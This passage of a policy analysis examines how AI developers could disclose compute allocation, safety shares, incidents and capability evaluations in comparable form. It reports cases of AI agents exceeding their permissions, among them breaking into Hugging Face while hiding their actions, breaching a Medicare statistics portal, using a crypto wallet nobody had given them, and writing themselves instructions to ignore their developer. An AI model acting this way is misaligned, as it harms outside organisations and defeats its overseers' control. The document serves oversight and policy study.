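Tomei and colleagues look to patents and drug development for ways to handle trade secrets. A European patent must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and in return the inventor gets a temporary monopoly. Drug companies disclose how they run trials, which regulatory stages a drug has reached and what remains uncertain, while protecting the product itself.

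The comparison with patents is weak, because a developer that revealed its training method in a risk report would get no monopoly in exchange. Drug disclosure is a more useful comparison, though drug companies can be open partly because they hold patents. A similar approach for AI would disclose how testers worked, what they found and how sure they are, but not how the developer built the model. Compute allocation is harder to disclose safely, because a rival could learn a developer's research priorities from it. Using broad categories or delaying publication would reduce that risk but make the disclosure somewhat less useful.

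### The cost to small firms

Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turns a start-up's operating margin of 13% into a loss of 7%. If nothing else changes, those figures imply that compliance costs rose from 10% of revenue to 30%. For a firm with $3 million in revenue, the increase would be $600,000 a year, which is 0.006% of revenue for a company with $10 billion.

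Scaling duties to a company's size, as Tomei and colleagues propose and California already does, would ease that burden. But a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of products built on other developers' models. A five-person company can sell an assistant with access to the records of a million patients, and an exemption would leave its customers without disclosures to compare.

Much of the cost comes from testing the underlying model, and a small firm needn't repeat those tests. It could pass on the developer's results and itself report only which records its assistant can open, which safeguards it has changed, and which leaks it has confirmed.

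## Measuring how computing power is allocated

A frontier developer has a limited number of chips, which it must divide among training new models, trying out research ideas, testing models for danger and serving customers. Tomei and colleagues want developers to publish how they make those choices, so that investors can see where a company puts its resources and how it balances innovation, safety and efficiency.

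Other readers want the figure to gauge how fast AI research is moving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets results. If a developer doubled its research compute, outsiders could therefore expect faster progress without waiting for a new model. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes another of the company's reasons for tracking compute, that it is among the easiest research inputs to verify.

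### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

Companies and regulators measure compute in three units. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and California's legal threshold uses this unit. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Dollars measure what the company pays for the chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that connects all three:

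cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Denain and Wu assume that pre-training reaches 15% to 35% of peak speed and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3. On those assumptions, a training run of 10²⁵ operations on H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could take 8 million to 19 million chip-hours and cost $12 million to $56 million.

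A count of operations leaves out the time that chips spend waiting. Chip-hours don't distinguish old chips from new ones unless the company converts the hours to a common chip type. Dollar figures don't show discounts and may leave out chips that the company owns. For example, the research spending that the Chinese developer Z.ai reported covers computing services it bought from others but not its own hardware. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

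Chip-hours, converted to a common chip type, are the best unit for comparing how two labs divide their compute, because job logs record chip-hours and the total can be checked against a cloud provider's bill.

### Where the categories blur

Tomei and colleagues suggest that companies disclose their compute spending each quarter on pre-training, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text from an enormous collection. Mid-training continues this process with selected material, and post-training shapes the model's behaviour, often by rewarding good answers. Inference is running a trained model to get answers.

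This list has no line for experiments, which may be the largest item. The research group Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its cloud spending in 2024 by combining reports of its total costs with estimates of what its released models cost to train. By its estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, but only about 10% of that went on the final training runs for those models. Most of the rest went on experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating artificial training data.

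Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their research compute spending when they went public. Final runs took about 12% of Z.ai's $216 million and 23% of MiniMax's $141 million. The MiniMax figure falls to about 12% without one family of models, whose training cost Denain and Wu could estimate only very roughly.

Post-training overlaps with safety work. Rewarding a model for refusing to help build a weapon is both, so two companies could reasonably report the same training job under different categories.

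Inference is just as hard to separate, because a developer's own coding agents use inference to do research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) separates inference for customers from inference inside the company, and also separates out the customer traffic that the company later uses for training. Its sample disclosure, which uses invented figures, puts that traffic at 2% of compute, the models that check for misuse at 4%, and idle chips at 7%. Under the five-part list, the misuse checks could count as safety work or as inference, and the idle chips would have no line.

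Dean and Larsen are mainly concerned with distinguishing capabilities work, which makes models more able, from everything else. They count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can sort every job correctly. They would rather label a harmless job as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, and they don't worry about jobs that use little compute.

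### One lab, several safety shares

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute, 50 on research and training and 50 on serving users. It describes seven of the units as safety work. Two go on safety research, two on safety training and three on monitoring the models that customers use. The lab could report any of these figures as its "safety share":

| Share | Safety units counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
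| 2% | 2 (research) | 100 (all compute) |
| 4% | 2 (research) | 50 (research and training) |
| 4% | 4 (research and training) | 100 (all compute) |
| 7% | 7 (research, training and monitoring) | 100 (all compute) |
| 8% | 4 (research and training) | 50 (research and training) |
| 14% | 7 (research, training and monitoring) | 50 (research and training) |

The 14% is the only figure that isn't a true share, because its numerator includes three units of monitoring, which is part of serving users, but its denominator excludes serving users. The 7% is a true share, but it combines research on future models with monitoring of current ones. A lab that wanted to look careful could report the 14%, while a rival with the same allocation might report the 4%.

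### What Anthropic has disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute allocation, along with measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its agents. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it wants to give the public more information while the world considers slowing AI development. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

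The 6% is therefore a share of research compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. It is most comparable to the 8% in the example. The same work would be less than 6% of all Anthropic's compute.

Some news reports did not make this distinction. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* said that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", and Scripps News used similar words. Reports also disagree about the 12%. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes it as the share of AI-conducted research that concerns safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work, whether or not that work concerns safety. Mint's wording fits either reading. The 6% is the safer figure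 to quote. To prevent such confusion, a standard would have to require the numerator and denominator next to every percentage.

Soni reports that Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capabilities work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. That rule is looser than Dean and Larsen's. Anthropic would apparently count a project that mostly helped safety but slightly improved capabilities as safety work, while Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work.

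A single week is also a short sample. If a lab doubled its research compute the following week to start a large training run, the share used for safety would halve even though safety staff used as many chips as before.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That number doesn't measure compute use, since an agent waiting for a reply uses almost none, while one that launches training jobs may occupy thousands of chips. An automatic monitor screened every action those agents took. According to Mint, it made more than a billion decisions that month. A lab could reasonably count the compute used for this screening as either safety work or research overhead.

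Anthropic's October share registration gives computing figures in dollars. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion, and more than that in the first half of 2026. It also owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements that run for seven to ten years, an average of $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Mowshowitz himself puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the two totals probably cover different contracts.

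These figures help an investor judge whether the company can pay its bills if growth slows, especially as it owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips. They don't show how it will divide the chips between research, safety and customers.

### What is known about OpenAI

Epoch AI cited a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the company's compute commitments for the year at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget. If both figures are right, OpenAI spent a little over half of its 2025 compute budget on research. None of these estimates shows how much went to safety research, because outsiders can estimate the training cost of a model OpenAI has released but have no similar way to estimate its spending on safety research.

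In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The pledge fixed the denominator at the amount secured by that date, so if the company's compute grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised share. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is strong, but it comes from people connected with the team, not from published records of chip use.

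In August 2026, OpenAI used the same percentage for something else, saying that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). An overhead is a percentage of the base it is added to, so if the work being monitored takes 100 units and the monitoring takes 20, monitoring makes up 17% of the total. To compare that with Anthropic's 6%, a reader would also need to know which work OpenAI was monitoring, and Anthropic's figure covers more kinds of safety work than monitoring.

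### Safety compute and risk

A larger share of compute for safety doesn't reliably mean lower risk, because some useful safety research needs very little compute. In an Anthropic experiment published in April 2026, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. With about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. An $18,000 expense would be too small to notice in any company-wide percentage. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents hadn't solved the problem.

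A company may also devote a large share of its computing power to safety in response to problems. OpenAI announced its monitoring overhead after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and it paused some training. Another company might report a smaller share because its models behave better and need less monitoring, or because its monitors are more efficient and can do the same checks on fewer chips.

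Compute figures also don't measure how staff are assigned. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Moving staff might barely change the share of compute the company uses for safety. The delay could raise that share even with no additional safety research, because total compute would include less training.

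The amount of compute a lab uses for capabilities is more useful for judging its pace than the share it uses for safety. If the safety share stays at 6% while capabilities compute triples, the lab is probably moving faster, but the share alone would not show this.

### Checking the figure against bills and logs

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job with its chip type, chip-hours, time and owner. For research jobs, the log would also link to the code and data used. For customer work, it would also record the model and the amount of text processed, plus a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one. The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

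Cloud bills would let the auditor check the total chip-hours in the logs. Suppose the bills show 10 million chip-hours, the logs account for 8.5 million and the developer can show that chips were idle for 0.7 million. The auditor would ask what happened to the remaining 0.8 million. Bills won't cover chips that the developer owns, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as purchase records and electricity use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also distinguishes between the compute a developer uses and the compute it owns.

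A developer could also pay another company to do research for it, and that work would not appear in the developer's logs or cloud bills. Dean and Larsen consider this one of the most worrying attacks, and propose that companies state explicitly that they haven't done it. An auditor could compare that statement with the company's payments to suppliers.

Bills don't show what a job was for, so the auditor would have to read some of the jobs. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that the company classes as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute was really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have only a 4% chance of missing it, but if the misclassified share was 2%, the chance would be more than half.

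Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which would be enough to test a claim that two-thirds of a lab's compute goes to capabilities work. But if that means six percentage points of total compute, the error would be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported. They also want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports.

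Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor measures like these. The evaluators are well placed to read job logs, but METR's current access excludes customer data, which would limit any check on work recorded as customer traffic.

### A definition for comparing two labs

To make compute figures comparable, each lab could report its chip-hours for a calendar quarter on the following lines, converted to a common chip at a published rate. The last column divides the 100 units from the earlier example, assuming that final training runs take a tenth of research compute.

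| Line | What it includes | Example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | All stages of training for released models, apart from safety training | 5 |
| Other research | Experiments, failed runs, data generation and the lab's own research agents | 41 |
| Safety research and training | Work intended to make models safer that has little or no effect on capabilities | 4 |
| Monitoring | Checks on customers' use and on the lab's own agents | 3 |
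| Serving users | Answering customers | 47 |
| Idle | Chips that are off, broken or waiting for work | 0 |

The safety share of research compute would be the third line divided by the sum of the first three, or 4 ÷ 50 = 8%. Monitoring would be reported separately, as 3% of all compute in use. A job that helped both safety and capabilities would count under training or other research. Customer traffic that the lab later trained on would count under other research, and outsourced work would count as the lab's own.

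Suppose a second lab uses 200 units of computing power, 150 of them for research and training, and nine of those 150 go to safety. Its safety share is 6%, lower than the first lab's, but it uses more than twice as much computing power for safety research and three times as much for capabilities work. Both labs would therefore have to publish their chip-hours alongside their percentages, with a delay if the totals would help a competitor.

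## Counting and comparing incidents

Incident reports are more direct evidence of how often a lab's models do harm than its chip allocation, which reveals little. But two companies' incident counts are comparable only if the companies agree on what counts as an incident, who reports it, how soon, what details the report includes, and who may read it.

An incident count can change depending on what is treated as one incident and whether near misses are included. Suppose a fault in a hospital's AI assistant sends 300 patients someone else's test results, and a nurse stops another 50 messages before they are sent. The hospital could report one incident for the single fault, 300 if it counts one per patient, or 350 if it also counts near misses.

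### The OECD's 29 items

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has produced the nearest thing to an agreed form for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items that a report could contain.

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, even indirectly. The harm can be damage to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of legally protected rights. The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. This category is broader than near misses because it would include an assistant with a known weakness that nobody has exploited.

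To choose the items, Perset and colleagues compared four existing schemes, including a public database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and collected 88 candidates. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 to fill gaps. Many items have a fixed list of answers, which makes reports easier to compare. Someone reporting the misdirected test results would pick a severity on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster", and could add the number of people affected.

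Only seven items are compulsory in an incident report: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, country, product and company are optional. If a patient and a journalist both reported the same fault in a hospital's AI system and left out the optional details, a reader might count it as two incidents.

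No item records exposure as a number. The closest is breadth of deployment, which is optional and has four categories, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. A product with a million users could fall into the same category as one with 500 million.

Anyone may file a report under the OECD framework. When Perset and colleagues wrote, however, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor still took its incidents from news outlets, so its totals depended on what journalists covered. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In the hospital example, the company has the message logs, but a patient who receives a stranger's results may be the first to notice the error.

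### Legal duties and deadlines

| Rule | What developers report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, any suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred | Department of Financial Services |
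| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | From awareness: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and national authorities |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework, since September 2026 | Misaligned behaviour that the company decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public |

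*California SB 53* (2025) defines its four kinds of incident narrowly. Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

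Only this last kind can apply before anyone suffers harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not by itself trigger the duty, but the European Code treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's deadline is counted from the day the developer discovers the incident. An analysis for the California Assembly described it as 15 days from the date of the incident, which would be much stricter because a developer can take months to find out what its agents did.

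SB 53 specifies four entries for an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An insurer would also want to know how many people were affected and how much the model was used, but the law requires neither.

Few outsiders will see these reports, because the public-records exemption for developers' summaries of internal risk covers them too. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary that combines the cases and omits the companies' names.

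In Europe, too, the public has no right to the reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* identifies another gap in the European Code, which has no category that cleanly covers an AI agent ignoring its instructions without breaching anyone's security or causing measurable harm.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

That gap became an issue for OpenAI in early September 2026, when Reuters revealed that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials had known about the takeover but did not consider it a security incident and chose not to disclose it, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company had acknowledged some other incidents, including a break-in at the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them.

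OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with reports on six cases. Any employee can now flag a suspected case (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Safety and alignment staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leaders.

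OpenAI's framework sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, especially those that affect other organisations, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI said it would have put its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face in this group, as Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. OpenAI's deadlines therefore apply only to its less serious cases, while the European Code sets shorter deadlines for some of the most serious events.

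By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, which OpenAI discovered in September.

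The 19 cases differ in how many events they cover. One covers 27 summaries in which a model had written itself unauthorised instructions, such as to ignore its developer's messages. Another covers uploads on two occasions months apart. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but a list of incidents would normally show it as one entry. The period the cases span is also uncertain. Forlini dates the earliest to January 2026, while Fried and Sabin reported that one began in October 2025.

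OpenAI warned that its September reports were incomplete and did not show how often its models misbehave. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for further cases.

Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Readers can't tell from a count alone whether OpenAI's list is long because its agents misbehave more than its competitors' agents, because it has searched harder, or because it publishes more of what it finds.

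### How Australia found out

The breach of an Australian government website shows how long a report can take to reach the people it concerns. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs.

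OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company knew about it. The email went to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the generic address. His government's inquiry will also examine why Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach themselves, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

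The Medicare breach was not among the six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September. Services Australia was still securing the portal that week, which was a good reason to delay publication but did not justify the month OpenAI had waited before telling the agency.

The agent in the Medicare breach reached no personal information, so the breach probably met none of California's four definitions. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify, because the agents tried to hide their actions, but during a cybersecurity test. Even if California's rules or the European Code had covered the Medicare breach, the report would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when a country should involve other countries.

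### From counts to rates

Four quantities determine how many incidents a company reports:

reported count = true rate × exposure × share detected × share reported

The true rate is how often incidents happen per unit of use. The share detected is the fraction of incidents the company notices, and the share reported is the fraction of detected incidents it discloses. OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach was partly a failure of detection, while in the case of the wiki it chose not to report.

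Suppose two firms sell similar assistants:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 40 | 10 |
| Sessions | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Reported rate per billion sessions | 4 | 10 |
| Share of incidents caught and reported | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 50 |
| True rate per billion sessions | 5 | 50 |

Firm A reports 40 incidents and Firm B reports ten, but Firm B's reported rate per session is two and a half times higher. After adjusting for the incidents each firm misses or withholds, Firm B's estimated rate is ten times higher. If Firm B improved its monitoring until it caught and reported 80% of its incidents, as Firm A does, it would report 40 instead of ten without any change in its product. A buyer who looked only at the reported figures would penalise Firm B for this improvement.

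Chance also matters when counts are small. Even if Firm B had caught every incident, ten in a billion sessions would be consistent with an underlying rate of about 5 to 18 per billion.

Sessions are easy to count, but the share of incidents that a company catches is much harder to measure. An auditor could estimate it by planting 100 realistic fake incidents and counting how many the firm's monitors flag, though the estimate would be too high if the fakes were easier to spot than real incidents. Reading random sessions won't work, because at Firm A's true incident rate an auditor would have to read about 200 million of them to expect to find one incident.

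Another method uses incidents that outsiders find on their own to estimate how complete a company's published list is. If users and journalists find ten of Firm A's incidents and eight are already on its list, the list probably contains about 80% of the total. If they find ten of Firm B's and only two are on its list, the figure is about 20%. These estimates are also likely to be too high, since outsiders and companies both tend to notice conspicuous failures. For OpenAI, the wiki and RubyGems episodes would count as incidents that outsiders found before the company published them.

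Changing the unit of exposure can reverse or erase a ranking of products by incident rate. A session might be a single question or a whole day's work by an agent with access to a firm's files. If Firm A's assistant has a true rate of 5 incidents per billion sessions and averages two actions per session, while Firm B's has a rate of 50 and averages 20 actions, both have a true rate of 2.5 incidents per billion actions. Firm B's product is then no more likely to go wrong in any one action, although its customers still face more incidents per session. Developers should therefore report agents' incidents per action as well as per session.

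OpenAI's 19 cases can't yield a rate in either unit, because the company selected them for disclosure and had not finished its review. The review covered billions of agent runs, so dividing 19 by that number would give a tiny figure that could falsely reassure readers.

### Driverless cars as the mature case

Driverless cars, unlike AI assistants, have a natural unit of exposure, a legal definition of the event and a record of human driving for comparison. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Under the 2025 version of the order, companies must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, within five days and lesser ones monthly.

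NHTSA publishes the reports with some redactions, so outsiders can examine individual crashes. Under this order, it doesn't collect the number of miles each company drove. The agency warns that its totals are not adjusted for exposure, and that companies whose cars transmit more data may learn of more crashes and so report more. Both warnings would apply to Firms A and B.

The robotaxi company Waymo supplies its own mileage figures. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The main objections concern whether the human drivers are in fact comparable.

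Waymo knows about nearly all its own crashes, but human drivers don't report all of theirs to the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo's published method has raised the human rate to allow for this. Without this adjustment, the reduction relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and newly qualified drivers, and cars too old to have automatic braking. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis make its streets safer, because those drivers are on its roads. It overstates Waymo's advantage if the passenger would otherwise have ridden with a sober professional in a new car. If such drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs.

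Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Robotaxis serve only parts of some cities, and a freeway mile usually involves fewer crashes than a mile of city streets. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location, but no adjustment can account for every difference in weather, traffic and time of day. A company could also lower its crash rate by driving more on easier roads, so regulators should collect mileage by type of road.

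Accounting for these objections could reduce the 82%, but probably not to zero. Waymo did the analysis itself, but anyone can check its crashes against the federal reports. An independent auditor would still need the company's records to check the miles.

Driving incidents can be counted per mile, but an email assistant has no equally convenient unit. Few hospitals know how often their clerks send results to the wrong patient, so a hospital might not be able to tell whether an assistant with a published leak rate was better or worse than the staff it replaced.

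### Near misses and the people who report them

The nurse who stopped 50 messages prevented harm, but those messages are as much evidence of the assistant's fault as the 300 that got through. Most of OpenAI's published cases did little lasting damage, but in response to them and other incidents, the company blocked its models from the live internet during training and tests and monitored more of what they did.

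Near-miss counts are a poor way to rank companies because they depend heavily on how willing staff are to report. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. Staff at an AI developer would need similar protection before they readily reported that their own experiment had gone wrong.

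OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and lets them do so anonymously. SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who report AI safety violations, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), but its main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found a problem might have to rely on company policy or general employment law.

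The public can also report critical safety incidents to California. That could help an outsider whose website an AI agent has attacked, if they can tell that an agent was responsible.

### Harm without precedent

Incident records are least useful for the disasters that most concern governments. Suppose Firm A has served 10 billion sessions without a catastrophe. The true rate could still be as high as three catastrophes per 10 billion sessions, by the same calculation that put the limit at 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests, and nobody would accept that rate.

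Waymo's record on deaths has the same weakness. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would lead to about three in 270 million miles. With so few events, a difference in deaths is much harder to prove than a difference in injury crashes.

The calculation for Firm A also assumes that next year's models will behave like this year's. A model with a new ability can cause a kind of harm not found in earlier logs. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as its most severe model-driven activity of this kind to date, so an insurer extrapolating from the company's earlier incidents would have underestimated what its agents could do.

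Near misses can give some warning, but only if the company finds them in time. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and used the cryptocurrency wallet in June, before the Hugging Face break-in in July. The earliest known record that OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach is from August, and it discovered the wallet use in September.

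## Reporting capability evaluations

Incident records describe harm that has already happened, so developers also test what a new model can do before they release it. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks with rules for marking the answers. Some evaluations cover useful skills such as programming. Others cover abilities that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and developers use those results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

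Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model solves problems that come up in laboratory work. She gathers 200 questions with agreed answers, decides which tools the model may use and how long it may work, and chooses a grader. The grader is often another AI model, so she checks a sample of its grades against human ones.

Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability. An evaluator rewords the instructions, adjusts the settings and tries again. Doing this on the questions that count towards the final score would make the score too high. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. An evaluator might explore with five questions, tune on 150 and keep 45 unseen for the final run.

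If a model answers 36 of 45 exam questions correctly, it scores 80%. That score doesn't show how many people would try to misuse the model, whether they could follow its advice in a real laboratory, or how much damage they would do if they succeeded.

### The details that change a score

With OpenAI's own software around the model, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that tests how efficiently a system learns. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A comparison between the 99.9% and a competitor's score on the standard software would reflect differences in software as well as in the models.

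Software is one of several details that a reader needs before comparing two results:

| Detail | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may test an early version and release a later one, or a cloud host may run a compressed copy that performs worse |
| Safeguards on or off | A model that refuses a question gets no marks for it, even if it knows the answer |
| Tools and time | Web search, code tools and longer reasoning usually raise scores |
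| Elicitation effort | A team that spends weeks on prompts will usually get more from a model than one that uses the default settings |
| Human baseline | A score of 40% could be worse than a student's or better than any specialist's |
| Pass threshold | One company may treat 60% as a warning, while another treats it as reassuring |
| Number of trials | A model that solves a task on 20% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time |
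| Leakage | A model that met the questions in training may simply remember the answers |

For dangerous abilities, the safeguards entry matters most, because a score with safeguards off shows what an attacker could get by defeating them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, often receives models for testing with safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Its scores could therefore be well above a developer's published ones without either being wrong. A developer that published scores with safeguards on and off would also show how much protection they add.

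Leakage is difficult for outsiders to detect because developers rarely publish their training data. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, starting with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety (MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). However, keeping the questions hidden also prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes.

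### What the reporting standards require

The most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and research groups. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge and consists of 28 questions about a developer's report. Some questions are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and those for tests marked automatically.

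| Group | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns, what results would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with the model's response |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, how experts wrote the marking rules, who or what did the marking, and how far markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get good answers |
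| Model performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they scored, or why there was no such group |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, a forecast of near-term performance, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

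These details can reveal changes to a benchmark that may not be clear from its name. For example, OpenAI changed the biology benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions before testing its o3 model on it. McCaslin and colleagues agree that such changes can improve a test, but a reader who didn't know about this one might compare o3's score with multiple-choice results.

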